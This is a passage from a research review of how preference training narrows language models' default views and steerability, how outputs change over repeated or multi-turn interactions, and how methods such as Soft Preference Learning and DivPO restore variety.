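- Steering: does it choose the matching answer when told to follow one pole's principle without exception?
- Recognition: can it pick out the answer that fits a stated principle, whatever it would choose itself?

A question counts as steerable, or as recognised, only if the model gets it right for both poles. A model that guessed at random would pass a quarter of the questions, and one that always gave the same answer would pass none.

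The researchers also removed the listed answers and had another model rate free-text replies from 1 to 7. A score of 7 means full agreement with the trained view or, in the steering test, with the requested one, and 4 is neutral. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 under SFT:

| Test | Before training | 48 updates | 1,314 updates | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable questions, multiple choice | 88% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
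| Free text, neutral prompt | 4.00 | 5.54 | 6.11 | 6.09 |
| Free text, told to take the opposite view | 6.28 | 5.94 | 4.89 | 5.12 |

By the end of training, the model chose the trained answer to almost every neutral question, and recognition had fallen from 76% to 11%. The results on work and family were nearly the same, so the model had learned a general preference, not just answers to particular questions.

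Steerability fell later and much less in free text than in multiple choice. After 1,314 updates, the models almost always chose the trained answer under both instructions, but when told to argue the opposite view in their own words, they still leaned towards that view. The multiple-choice test therefore overstates the loss for a user who wants an argument. Steerability probably fell most in multiple choice because training consisted only of choosing between two listed answers.

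Like habituation, this is a loss of responsiveness, but habituation weakens the response to whatever is repeated. Here, training repeated the neutral questions, and the model's response to them grew stronger, while its response to contrary instructions, which never appeared in training, weakened. There was also no reward to get used to, since the model was trained with SFT.

### Longer training and a weaker penalty

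DPO gives the clearest evidence that a narrow default and a loss of steerability can come apart. The default collapsed almost completely at every strength of the penalty. But steerability stayed above 80% with β = 2, and fell below 25% with β = 0.05. (Dierking and colleagues use β for the inverse, so their values of 0.5 and 20 correspond to 2 and 0.05 here.)

Under RLHF, the model chose the trained answer to 52% of neutral questions with a penalty weight of β = 0.2, 69% with β = 0.05 and 92% with β = 0.001. A reward model trained on labels that split 75 to 25 had nearly the same effect as one trained on unanimous labels, so optimisation again amplified a majority. Multiple-choice steerability declined during training at every β, and it declined faster when the penalty was weaker.

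The free-text results under RLHF don't fit this pattern. Steerability fell during training, but a weaker penalty didn't make it fall further. The average score dropped from 6.28 before training to 4.31 with β = 0.1 and to 5.38 with β = 0.001.

One possible reason is that the KL penalty in these runs compared only the relative odds of the two listed answers, so it did not constrain the rest of the model's behaviour. With β = 0.1, the trained models gave the two answer sentences a combined probability of only 19%, and the judge rejected 31% of their free-text replies as malformed. Some of the apparent loss of steerability may therefore be general damage to the model, which a penalty covering all possible text would limit.

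The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty also doesn't predict that the model would become harder to steer. It applies to each prompt separately, and no training prompt asked for the opposite view. The effect must have spread from neutral prompts to prompts with instructions because the same weights produce the answers to both.

### Can't or won't?

A model that fails to follow an instruction may be unable to identify which of two answers the instruction calls for, or it may identify the right one and still give the other. Dierking and colleagues found that in most steering failures, the model also failed to identify the right answer for the same question.

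They then trained the collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions, for both poles. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models still chose the originally trained answer to 90% of neutral questions. Free-text steerability reached 6.63, slightly above its starting level, although about 13% of the replies were malformed. So it seems possible to restore steerability without changing the default much.

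However, a model can fail the recognition test without having lost any knowledge. The test also lists two answers, so a model that has learned to pick the trained answer from any such pair will fail it. The models could still argue for the opposite view, and recognition recovered after only a few updates, which suggests that the knowledge was still there. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks.

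The researchers repeated the SFT experiment on 719 political survey questions, chosen because very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans hold opposite majority views on them. Training towards one group lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%, so a failure to recognise the right answer looks even less likely to be the cause of the loss. Recognition training helped here too, raising both to about 65%.

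All of these results come from deliberately one-sided training on multiple-choice questions, with one run per setting. Dierking and colleagues make no claim about deployed models, whose training combines many objectives and values.

### Choosing the mix of views

Restoring steerability leaves the default narrow. Dierking and colleagues therefore also propose a way for developers to decide how often each view should appear when the prompt doesn't ask for one. If p is the model's distribution over views and q is the developer's target, training maximises

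E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · KL(p ‖ q)

where λ sets the price of missing the target. At the optimum, the share of each view s is

p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α, with α = λ / (λ + β)

Here p_RLHF is the distribution that ordinary RLHF would give. Suppose a model trained that way would express one of two views 98% of the time, β is 0.1 and the target is an even split. With λ = 0.1, α is 0.5 and the odds fall from 49 to 1 to 7 to 1, which reduces the more common view's share to 87.5%. With λ = 0.9, its share falls to about 60%. The relative odds of answers that express the same view stay as they were under ordinary RLHF, so the method changes how often a view appears but doesn't add variety to how the model expresses it.

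Estimating p for every prompt would take many samples, so the practical version, stance-distribution matching, pools the answers to all prompts related to a dimension. One judge model picks those prompts and another rates the stance of each answer. Stances that appear less often than their target rate earn extra reward. With pooling, a model can meet the target by always giving the same answer to each question, as long as it takes different sides on different questions. Dierking and colleagues consider this arguably the more natural goal, but someone who asks the same question five times might still get the same view five times.

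The method was tested in two runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each run rewarded one pole of one dimension and set a target for another dimension. In the first run, the probability of the rewarded answer rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the probability rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The targets were therefore only partly met, and it is still unknown whether such models stay steerable.

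### Released models and learning from examples

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model a description of a task and some examples, such as one person's earlier survey answers, and measured how well it predicted the next answer. Their collection has more than 90 such tasks, including predicting opinions, tastes and draws from random distributions.

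When models had to use examples in the prompt to adapt to a particular person or an unfamiliar distribution, they were significantly less accurate after instruction tuning in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, also with examples in the prompt, they were more accurate after tuning in eight of 24 comparisons and less accurate in two, so they could evidently still use examples to work out what a task required.

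The fall in accuracy was often small, and overconfidence was the larger problem. When Gemma predicted individual people's answers to the World Values Survey, its accuracy fell from 42.1% before tuning to 40.4% after. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's real answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, so the typical probability of the real answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. The tuned model left far too little probability for answers other than its best guess.

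These models had been through several training stages, so the comparison can't show whether preference training caused the loss. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) tested Olmo 3 after each stage and found that DPO lowered steerability in both the Instruct and Think lines, though it rose again in Think's final stage. But the effects were small, and the models were steered by changing their internal activations, not their prompts.

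Sorensen and colleagues' remedy, Spectrum Tuning, is a form of SFT on descriptions, each followed by many examples in random order. The model learns to predict each answer from those before it. On new multiple-choice tasks, the resulting models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons, though accuracy was mostly unchanged. Given only a description, they produced an average of 37 different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with 12 for the instruction-tuned models and 6 for the base models. On general ability tests, they did about as well as the base models and generally worse than the instruction-tuned ones.

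The main version started from base models, but a version that started from the instruction-tuned models did nearly as well. Its loss on the multiple-choice tasks was 8% higher than the main version's, while the loss of the instruction-tuned models without this training was more than two and a half times as high. More training can therefore restore the ability to adapt to examples.

### When preference training helps

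In other tests, models were easier to steer after preference training. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, asked models built on Llama 2 to write statements from the point of view of, for example, a political liberal who supports higher military spending. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the requested stance. The success rate was 81.1% after SFT, 87.8% after DPO and 90.3% after RLHF. The RLHF models had different training data from the others, so the gain from DPO to RLHF is less certain than the gain from SFT to DPO.

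When asked to adopt a view, the RLHF models also produced a narrower range of statements, with up to 58.2% less semantic diversity. The researchers also compared each model's default answers to the survey questions with how easily it could be steered to each side. Models were more steerable towards their default side only 51.5% of the time, so a released model's default is a poor guide to which views it can adopt.

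Gains in general instruction-following are smaller. IFEval, a common benchmark, tests requirements that a program can check, such as length, format and keywords. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), a model met every requirement in 52.7% of prompts at the start, 52.3% after SFT and 54.9% after DPO. Keeping to a word limit is quite different from arguing against the position a model usually takes. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) notes that earlier benchmarks had not tested instructions that go against the habits a model learns in training.

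Released models still respond to views in the prompt. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) put arguments for one side of a contentious question in the prompts of five models. Agreement with that side rose in most cases and never fell.

### Two kinds of steering

These results conflict less than they seem, because the tests measure different abilities. Liu, Diab and Fried gave the model a stance and asked for one statement supporting it. Raters presumably reward following such instructions, so preference training should improve this ability. Sorensen and colleagues asked models to infer a person's views from examples while staying suitably uncertain about the next answer. Rewarding the single best answer does not train a model to preserve that uncertainty.

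*SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models predict the spread of people's answers, similarly found that instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree and worsened them where people are divided. The effect turned negative above an entropy of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, which for a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24.

This doesn't explain why Dierking and colleagues' models also stopped following explicit instructions. That probably happened because the right answer in their training never depended on a stated view, so the models could do well while ignoring one. Ordinary preference data contain many different requests, and an answer that ignores the request will usually lose the comparison.

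Ordinary SFT data can have a milder form of the same problem. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three common datasets depended on background text supplied by the user. This may teach models to give such text less weight. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), Goyal and colleagues showed that training a model on answers it already knows makes it rely more on its memory than on the prompt. In their experiments, reliance on information in the prompt first rose and then fell during instruction tuning.

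In recognition training and Spectrum Tuning, unlike in one-sided data, the right answer to the same question changes with the principle or the examples in the prompt. If this explanation is right, mixing contrary instructions into one-sided training from the start should prevent most of the loss of steerability, even if the default still collapses. Dierking and colleagues added their recognition questions only after the models had collapsed, so their experiments don't test this.

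## Does a model in use become less varied or less responsive as interactions repeat?

One-sided training changes a model before most users start using it. But a user may also feel that a chatbot was lively at first and has become repetitive. The model's weights normally stay fixed during that time, so something other than further training must explain the impression.

The prompt is the most obvious possible cause of such a change, since it grows with every turn of a conversation. Some products also save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, so the model can receive a different prompt even when the user types the same request. For example, a note that the user enjoys puns could lead the model to make every later joke a pun.

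The developer can also replace the model, or rewrite the instructions that precede each conversation, without announcing it. A replacement changes the answers for everyone at once, but a single user would struggle to distinguish it from a gradual effect of their own requests. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing a dated version that the developer has promised not to change.

### Running out of new jokes

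If the prompt and the model both stay the same, every fresh conversation draws from the same distribution. The answers can still seem to get duller. Suppose a model has five coffee jokes and tells each of them 20% of the time. The first joke is certain to be new to the user. The second is new with probability 0.8, because there is a one-in-five chance of hearing the first again. Request number n brings a new joke with probability

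0.8^(n − 1)

If a model chooses independently among five equally likely answers, the chance that its answer is new to the user is 0.8⁹, or about 13%, on the tenth request and about 1.4% on the twentieth. The user sees fewer new answers over time, even though the model's entropy stays at log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

When a user repeatedly asks for a joke about coffee, the chance of a new one falls steeply and then levels off, as in a typical habituation curve. The decline is also specific, since a request for a joke about tea will probably still produce a new one. But there is no recovery, because the chance of a new coffee joke is no higher after a month without requests, and no dishabituation, because it is no higher after a joke about tea. Only the user's reaction could recover, if the old jokes become funny again after a break, so any habituation here would be in the user.

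For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT between January and March 2023, using ten differently worded requests and a new conversation each time. About 90% of the jokes were versions of the same 25. A joke about a scarecrow that wins an award for being "outstanding in his field" appeared 140 times. Jokes about a tomato, a maths book and atoms appeared about 120 times each, so four jokes made up half of the total. At these rates, a user who asked in ten new conversations had a 78% chance of getting the scarecrow joke at least once and a 41% chance of getting it more than once.

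As with the five coffee jokes, the repetition came from a narrow distribution, not from earlier requests. The study can't show that preference training caused that narrowness, because the researchers had no access to the model behind ChatGPT and did not test a base model. All 25 jokes were easy to find online, so a base model might have favoured some of them too.

Newer models may have a larger stock of jokes. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a long report on the model's behaviour in tests, describes Claude Opus models as mostly recycling puns from the internet, and the new model as writing decent ones that seem original, such as one about a cartographer whose marriage suffered from "too much projection". This is a developer's impression of its own product and includes no count of repeats, so it doesn't replicate the joke study, since a model could write an original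 pun and then give the same one in every new conversation.

### What recovery would mean for a chatbot

Within a single conversation, a model can respond differently to the same request because the text before it has changed. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann, 2026) describes habituation as the effect of a similar change in a system's internal state. A stimulus alters that state in a way that weakens the system's response, which recovers when the stimulus stops. The paper's examples include fruit flies, which jump less often as sudden darkness repeats, and an electrical circuit whose output voltage shrinks under repeated pulses.

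Engineers have deliberately built habituation into machines. *Novelty Detection on a Mobile Robot Using Habituation* describes a robot in which a simulated connection weakens while a stimulus is present and recovers when the stimulus stops.

A chatbot's nearest equivalent to the internal state is the text of the conversation, which changes when messages are added but doesn't return to an earlier state by itself. If the user writes nothing for a week, the next reply comes from the same distribution as it would have after a minute, unless the product adds the date or edits the history. Waiting therefore can't produce recovery, but other messages might, by moving the repeated one further back in the conversation.

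Starting a new conversation is not a good test of recovery because it removes the history altogether. It is like playing the tone to a second cat that has never heard it, which would wake up whether or not the first cat had habituated.

### Asking for another answer

When a user asks for "another" joke, the earlier jokes are in the prompt, so the model can avoid them. If the model with five jokes never repeated one within a conversation, five requests in one conversation would produce all five, while one request in each of five new conversations would produce 3.4 different jokes on average.

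The closest evidence comes from tests in which models gave several answers in one response, such as West and Potts's lists of ten random numbers. Models trained beyond the base stage mostly avoided repeats in these lists, while base models didn't, so the later training seems to strengthen the tendency to avoid repeats. Separate turns may work a little differently because the user's messages come in between, but the model can still read its earlier answers.

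This resembles habituation in that the mugging joke becomes less likely once the model has told it and likely again in a new conversation. But the user asked for something different and got a complete answer, whereas habituation would mean a weaker response to the request, such as progressively worse jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* did find that quality fell as a list went on, but a shortage of good answers would explain that just as well.

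### Sentences that become more likely with repetition

A base model can do the opposite of habituating when the same sentence keeps appearing in the text. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 750 million weights on Wikipedia articles, without preference training. They fed it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and measured the probability it gave each token at every repetition.

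After a single repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were more likely than the first time. The average probability kept rising with further repetitions, then levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words, though the effect was stronger for sentences to which the model had assigned a high probability from the start.

The effect can trap a model in a loop if a program always picks the most likely next token. Once the model writes a sentence, it may become more likely to write it again and never stop. In one example, an article about a lunar crater ends in endless copies of a sentence about "the southern edge of the northern highlands". People hardly ever write like this. In the Wikipedia text, about 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before.

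Psychologists call a response that grows with repetition sensitisation. Since the model had learned only to predict text, preference training can't be the cause.

Xu and colleagues also trained the model to do the reverse. They showed it artificially repeated sentences and penalised it unless each token's probability was a fixed fraction λ of its value at the previous repetition. If λ were 0.5, for example, a probability of 80% should fall to 40% and then to 20%. This training reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A language model can therefore learn a response that fades with repetition, but here it took training designed for that purpose, and the penalty did not encourage the response to recover afterwards.

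Changing the subject is another way out of a loop. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) tested three base models from the Qwen and Olmo families. One of its methods, called "habituation", is a rule added from outside the model that makes recently used tokens less likely. This removed word-for-word loops. When the researchers also introduced a new subject at intervals, the average surprise scores given by a judge model rose from 1.4–2.0 to 2.8–3.0.

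This may look like dishabituation, but the livelier text followed a new subject, not a return to the old one.

### Drifting away from instructions

A model can also respond less to the instructions it got at the start of a conversation as the conversation continues. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by making two copies of a chatbot talk to each other. Each copy had its own system prompt, a standing instruction such as "Always reply in French". At each round, the researchers replaced one copy's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a program checked whether the reply followed the instruction.

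In 200 conversations of eight rounds each, two copies of Llama 2 Chat (70 billion parameters) talked to each other, each with its own instruction. As a conversation went on, the model followed its own instruction less and began to follow the one given only to the other copy. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its instruction.

Li and colleagues suspect that attention is responsible. When a model produces a token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, and these weights add up to 1. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the system prompt's share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. A decline caused only by the growing length of the text would have been smoother. In the researchers' simplified mathematical account, the model's own text stays within a narrow range of internal states, while the user's text can widen that range.

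To test the idea, they increased the system prompt's share of attention from s to s^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its instruction more reliably but scored lower on a general knowledge test. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because extra attention might strengthen any instruction, whatever had weakened it.

Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also helped, and it worked best late in the conversation. This is strong evidence against habituation, which would weaken the response to a repeated instruction. The instruction had originally appeared only once, and its influence faded as other text accumulated, which is more like forgetting. The researchers left the test question out of the history, so it was no more familiar in round eight than in round one.

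Li and colleagues measured drift only in chat models, so they can't attribute it to preference training. They suggest that models drift because developers train them to continue text or handle single exchanges, then use them for long conversations. If so, drift comes from too little training on long conversations rather than too much training overall.

*Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), a related study that did include base models, measured how closely models match the style of the person they are talking to. Base models matched the other speaker more than instruction-tuned models did, and often more than people do. If some of the drift comes from picking up the other speaker's habits, later training may well reduce it.

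### Losing track over several turns

Long conversations can also make answers worse. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions, for tasks such as programming, mathematics and summarising, into pieces. One problem is to work out how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals the other facts one turn at a time.

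Fifteen models performed 39% worse on average this way. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to see what had changed. A model's aptitude, its 90th-percentile score on an instruction, fell by 16% on average. Its unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, rose by 112%. Repeated runs of the same task therefore became less alike, at least in quality.

They also tried restating all the pieces in a final message. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

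| Model | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn | One piece per turn, then all restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

Splitting the instruction lowered scores only slightly when all the pieces arrived together. Restating the pieces at the end of a multi-turn conversation recovered about half of the loss, but scores were still 14 to 18 points lower than for the same pieces in a new conversation, so something in the earlier turns must have interfered. Laban and colleagues found that models often attempted a full answer before they had all the facts, then relied too much on that answer later.

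This pattern has little in common with habituation. The user's messages differed, so there was no repeated stimulus to get used to, and increasing the number of turns beyond two made little difference. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini already became less reliable when the instruction was split into two pieces, and splitting it into as many as eight had no major further effect.

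All 15 models had been trained beyond the base stage, so the study can't show which stage, if any, causes the problem. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models misjudge what the user wants and haven't lost any ability. They report that a method based on this idea significantly reduced the drop in performance in a range of models.

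### When two copies of a model talk

Conversations between copies of one model best match the complaint that everything ends up the same. For its 2025 system card on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. Their messages then became increasingly grateful and spiritual. By the 30th turn, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages.

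In 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, 96 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that a system tends to approach from many starting points. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests where the model had a specific task or role. When the copies could end the conversation, they usually ended it after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase.

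In *Claude Finds God*, an interviewer talking to two of the company's researchers, Bowman and Fish, described the pattern as some sort of feedback loop. Each copy's output is the other's input, so a slight tendency can build up. As a hypothetical example, if each message were 10% more effusive than the one before, the 30th message after the opening one would be about 17 times as effusive as the opening one. If each were 10% less effusive, hardly any enthusiasm would be left by then.

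Later models end their conversations differently. Anthropic's 2026 system card repeats the experiment with 200 conversations per model. The spiritual ending appeared in 32% of conversations for Claude Opus 4.1 and in none for the 4.5 models or later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended 66% of its conversations by exchanging single emoji, and Opus 4.6 ended 57% that way. For Claude Mythos Preview, 55% of conversations ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish.

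*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) finds a similar pattern in other models. Late in a conversation with itself, each model settled into a range of responses distinct from those of the other models. This happened again when the researchers repeated selected conversations.

Conversation length alone can't explain why different models settle into different states, so something about how developers made them must matter. Preference training is only one possible reason, because neither system card includes a base model for comparison. Later training may partly explain which subjects models settle on. In eight pairs of models, *As a Language Model* (2026) found that, on prompts inviting self-reference, base models had an average self-reference score of 0.72, compared with 1.90 for instruction-tuned models in their usual chat format. Base models also settle into loops,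 so looping itself doesn't require such training.

These conversations become less varied, but this is not a fading response to a fixed stimulus. Each message differs from the last, at least until the loop sets in, and Claude Opus 4's replies became more intense before they gave way to silence. The system cards do not report whether a new subject revived the conversation, which would test whether the decline was specific to the old one.

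### Saying "hi" a hundred times

Anthropic's 2026 system card also describes the nearest thing to a classic habituation experiment, in which a user repeatedly sends the message "hi". In informal tests, Claude Sonnet 3.5 warned that it would stop responding and then sent only "[No response]", while Claude Opus 4 gave a fun fact about each number.

Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview on a larger scale. For about seven turns, the model remarked on the repetition. It then started a story, a newsletter or a series of facts and elaborated on it over 50 to 100 turns, often building to a climax at a round number. One story featured eleven animals in a land called Hi-topia. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emoji, or just "hi".

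The stimulus was constant and the response eventually declined, so the first sign of habituation is present. The long rise before the decline doesn't rule out habituation, because an animal's response can also grow before it fades. But the account doesn't cover the other signs. The model often wrote that it would be glad to answer anything other than "hi", but this doesn't show how it would have responded to another message.

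A long conversation without a purpose may be enough on its own to cause the decline. Most of Opus 4.6's conversations with itself also shrank to single emoji, although they began with varied and substantial messages. Short replies could also lead to more short replies, as in Xu and colleagues' loops. Anthropic gives no figures for the length of the replies and did not run the experiment on a base model.

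A limited search of preprints found no study that tests a transformer, the type of network behind these models, for all four signs of habituation, though one may exist in journals. Researchers do test for related kinds of learning, such as classical conditioning. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026), for example, checks whether a model avoids a keyword that repeatedly led to an error earlier in the text.

The "hi" experiment would need only a few additions. Once the replies had shrunk, researchers could send a different greeting to test for specificity, then "hi" again to test for dishabituation. To test for recovery, they could talk about something else for 50 turns before returning to "hi". Dishabituation and recovery would be harder to tell apart than in animals, because nothing happens to a chatbot between messages, so both tests would need other text in between. A second conversation of the same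 length, with varied messages in place of "hi", would show whether length alone shortens the replies. The researchers should also give a base model the same conversation to continue. If its replies shrank just as much, preference training would not be needed to explain the decline.

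## Can variety be kept or recovered, and what does that show about the causes?

Every method for restoring the variety that a model's answers lost in training assumes some explanation for the loss. Whether the method works is evidence about that explanation, though often weaker evidence than it seems.

### Raising the temperature

Perhaps training only makes a model overconfident, so that it gives its most probable answers too often but still ranks the others sensibly. If so, a higher sampling temperature should restore variety without retraining. At temperature T, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, which flattens the distribution when T is above 1.

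Suppose a model usually tells the mugging joke, sometimes garbles it, and hardly ever tells the cold brew joke:

| Answer | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging joke | 97% | 83.0% | 57.2% |
| Garbled joke | 2.9% | 14.3% | 28.3% |
| Cold brew joke | 0.1% | 2.7% | 14.5% |

By the time the cold brew joke makes up one answer in seven, more than a quarter of the answers are garbled. Changing the temperature never changes the ranking, so an idea ranked below the errors stays below them. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that real models also rank many valid answers among invalid ones.

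Language models also apply the temperature to every token, so small risks add up. If each token in a 200-token answer has a 0.1% chance of being a particular wrong one at T = 1, 18% of answers contain at least one mistake. At T = 1.4, the risk per token rises to about 0.7%, and 76% of answers contain at least one mistake.

Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, traced errors in arithmetic to single tokens of this kind. In one problem, Llama 3.1 8B had to fill in the price of a pair of cleats. Its most likely token, 20, led to the correct total of 115, but when the sampler chose 30 instead, the model reached 105. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise such positions, then used the most likely token there and kept the temperature high elsewhere. This gave a better trade-off between accuracy and variety at high temperatures, although they measured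 variety only by wording.

*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues) reports that answers to open-ended prompts stay similar even at high temperatures, and attributes part of the problem to the markers that divide a chat into turns. Simple overconfidence therefore seems to be at most part of the explanation. However, raising the temperature is an imperfect test of overconfidence, because flattening each token's distribution is different from flattening the distribution over whole answers.

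### Splitting the KL penalty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, found a way to train in a temperature for whole answers. They start from the fact that the KL penalty combines two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the model's entropy. H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, measures how unlikely the model's answers are under the reference model. Ordinary RLHF gives both the same weight, β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight, α, and maximises

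E[r] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

The optimum is proportional to π_ref^(β/α) · exp(r/α), which is the ordinary optimum raised to the power β/α. The ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature on complete answers. In the earlier example of two jokes that start out equally common, 60% of raters preferred the mugging joke, and the ordinary optimum at β = 0.1 gave it a probability of 98%. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces that to 88%, and α = 1 reduces it to 60%, the same as the share of raters who preferred it.

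The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. With DPO, both printed examples are about a Dr. Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the two breaks down into fragments of computer code. With α/β = 2, both stories remain readable and the doctors have different names.

Slocum and colleagues then compared methods on nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine, and beat every other sampling method on six. Quality still fell as α rose, possibly because some disagreement among raters is error, and a model that reproduces all of it also reproduces the errors. In mathematics, plain DPO was best on easy and medium problems, but on hard school problems with 128 attempts each, the new method did 10% better than DPO.

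The loss of variety is better explained by a reward that is too strong relative to the entropy term. One paper attributes the loss to the KL penalty, but without any penalty the best policy would give only a single answer, and the paper's remedy strengthens one half of the penalty.

The method's success doesn't show even that. Suppose raters like the two jokes equally, but narrow SFT data have left the reference model telling the mugging joke nine times as often as the other. Ordinary preference training would keep those odds. With α/β = 2, they fall to 3 to 1, because the new exponent flattens the reference model's probabilities as well as the effect of the reward. The method would add variety here even though preference training had removed none.

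### Preferring rare good answers

Other researchers leave the penalty alone and change which answers the training favours. MARA and inverse probability scaling do this by adjusting rewards. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO) changes the pairs used for DPO instead:

1. The model writes a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers near the top of the range of scores form one group, and answers near the bottom form another.
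3. The preferred answer is the most unusual one in the top group.
4. The rejected answer is the most common one in the bottom group.

Ordinary DPO training contrasts the best answer with the worst, while DivPO accepts a slightly lower score to get a rarer answer. Measures of rarity included the model's probability for an answer and how often the answer's words appeared in the pool of answers.

For one task, they asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. More than 10% of these people were called Astrid. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it had the required format and 0 if it didn't. DPO paired valid answers with invalid ones, while DivPO also paired rare valid answers with common valid ones. The paper gives percentages, which convert to these approximate counts for 10,000 answers from each model:

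| Training | Valid answers | Different values per attribute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,550 | 1,100 |
| DPO, answers collected beforehand | 9,930 | 2,000 |
| DPO, new answers throughout training | 10,000 | 850 |
| DivPO, new answers throughout training | 9,980 | 5,400 |

DivPO greatly increased variety, and a separate reward model scored its answers about as highly as the others. The paper's reported gain of 45.6% over DPO is in percentage points, since the share of different values was 8.5% with DPO and 54.1% with DivPO.

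The third row is more informative about causes. DPO on fresh answers more than doubled the number of valid answers, but those answers contained fewer different names, cities and occupations. A preference for familiar text among human raters can't explain the loss, because no raters took part and the reward was no higher for Astrid than for any other name. Self-reinforcing updates could explain it, because a common valid answer has more chances to appear as the preferred one. When the researchers collected the answers beforehand, which limits this feedback, the number of different values rose.

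In a second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. DivPO produced 75% more different words than DPO, with a reward-model score about 6% lower. When the original Llama model turned those words into paragraphs, the gain in different words shrank to 15% and the loss of quality to 2%.

DPO doesn't inevitably make a model less varied, because the result depends on the preference pairs. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) have the trained model rewrite the base model's answers. They then remove unsafe or unhelpful ones and build pairs that favour answers unlike the others.

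### Multiplying quality by difference

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, include variety in the reward. For each answer in a group, they use a classifier to find the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, then multiply the answer's quality score by that share to get its reward.

Suppose a model writes four programming jokes, two of which make the same pun on "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the three others, so its share is 2/3, while the other two jokes each have a share of 1. If all four had a quality score of 6, multiplying the scores by the shares would give rewards of 4, 4, 6 and 6. Training would then make the bug jokes less likely. A fifth joke that was different but very bad would gain little, because its low quality score would keep its reward low.

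The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 prompts from real users. They counted distinct answers on *NoveltyBench* and measured quality by how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers on a standard benchmark, after adjusting for length:

| Training | Distinct answers per prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Quality only (GRPO) | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
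| Quality × diversity | 5.49 | 55.2% |

The combined reward did best on both measures. Its win rate on a separate set of hard prompts was 31.1%, compared with 33.9% for GRPO, a difference that could be due to chance.

Part of the gain depended on Li and colleagues' decision to stop dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, a step that magnifies small gaps in quality. With that step restored, the combined reward gave only 3.35 distinct answers. Dropping the step without adding the diversity reward gave 2.28, so neither change achieved much by itself.

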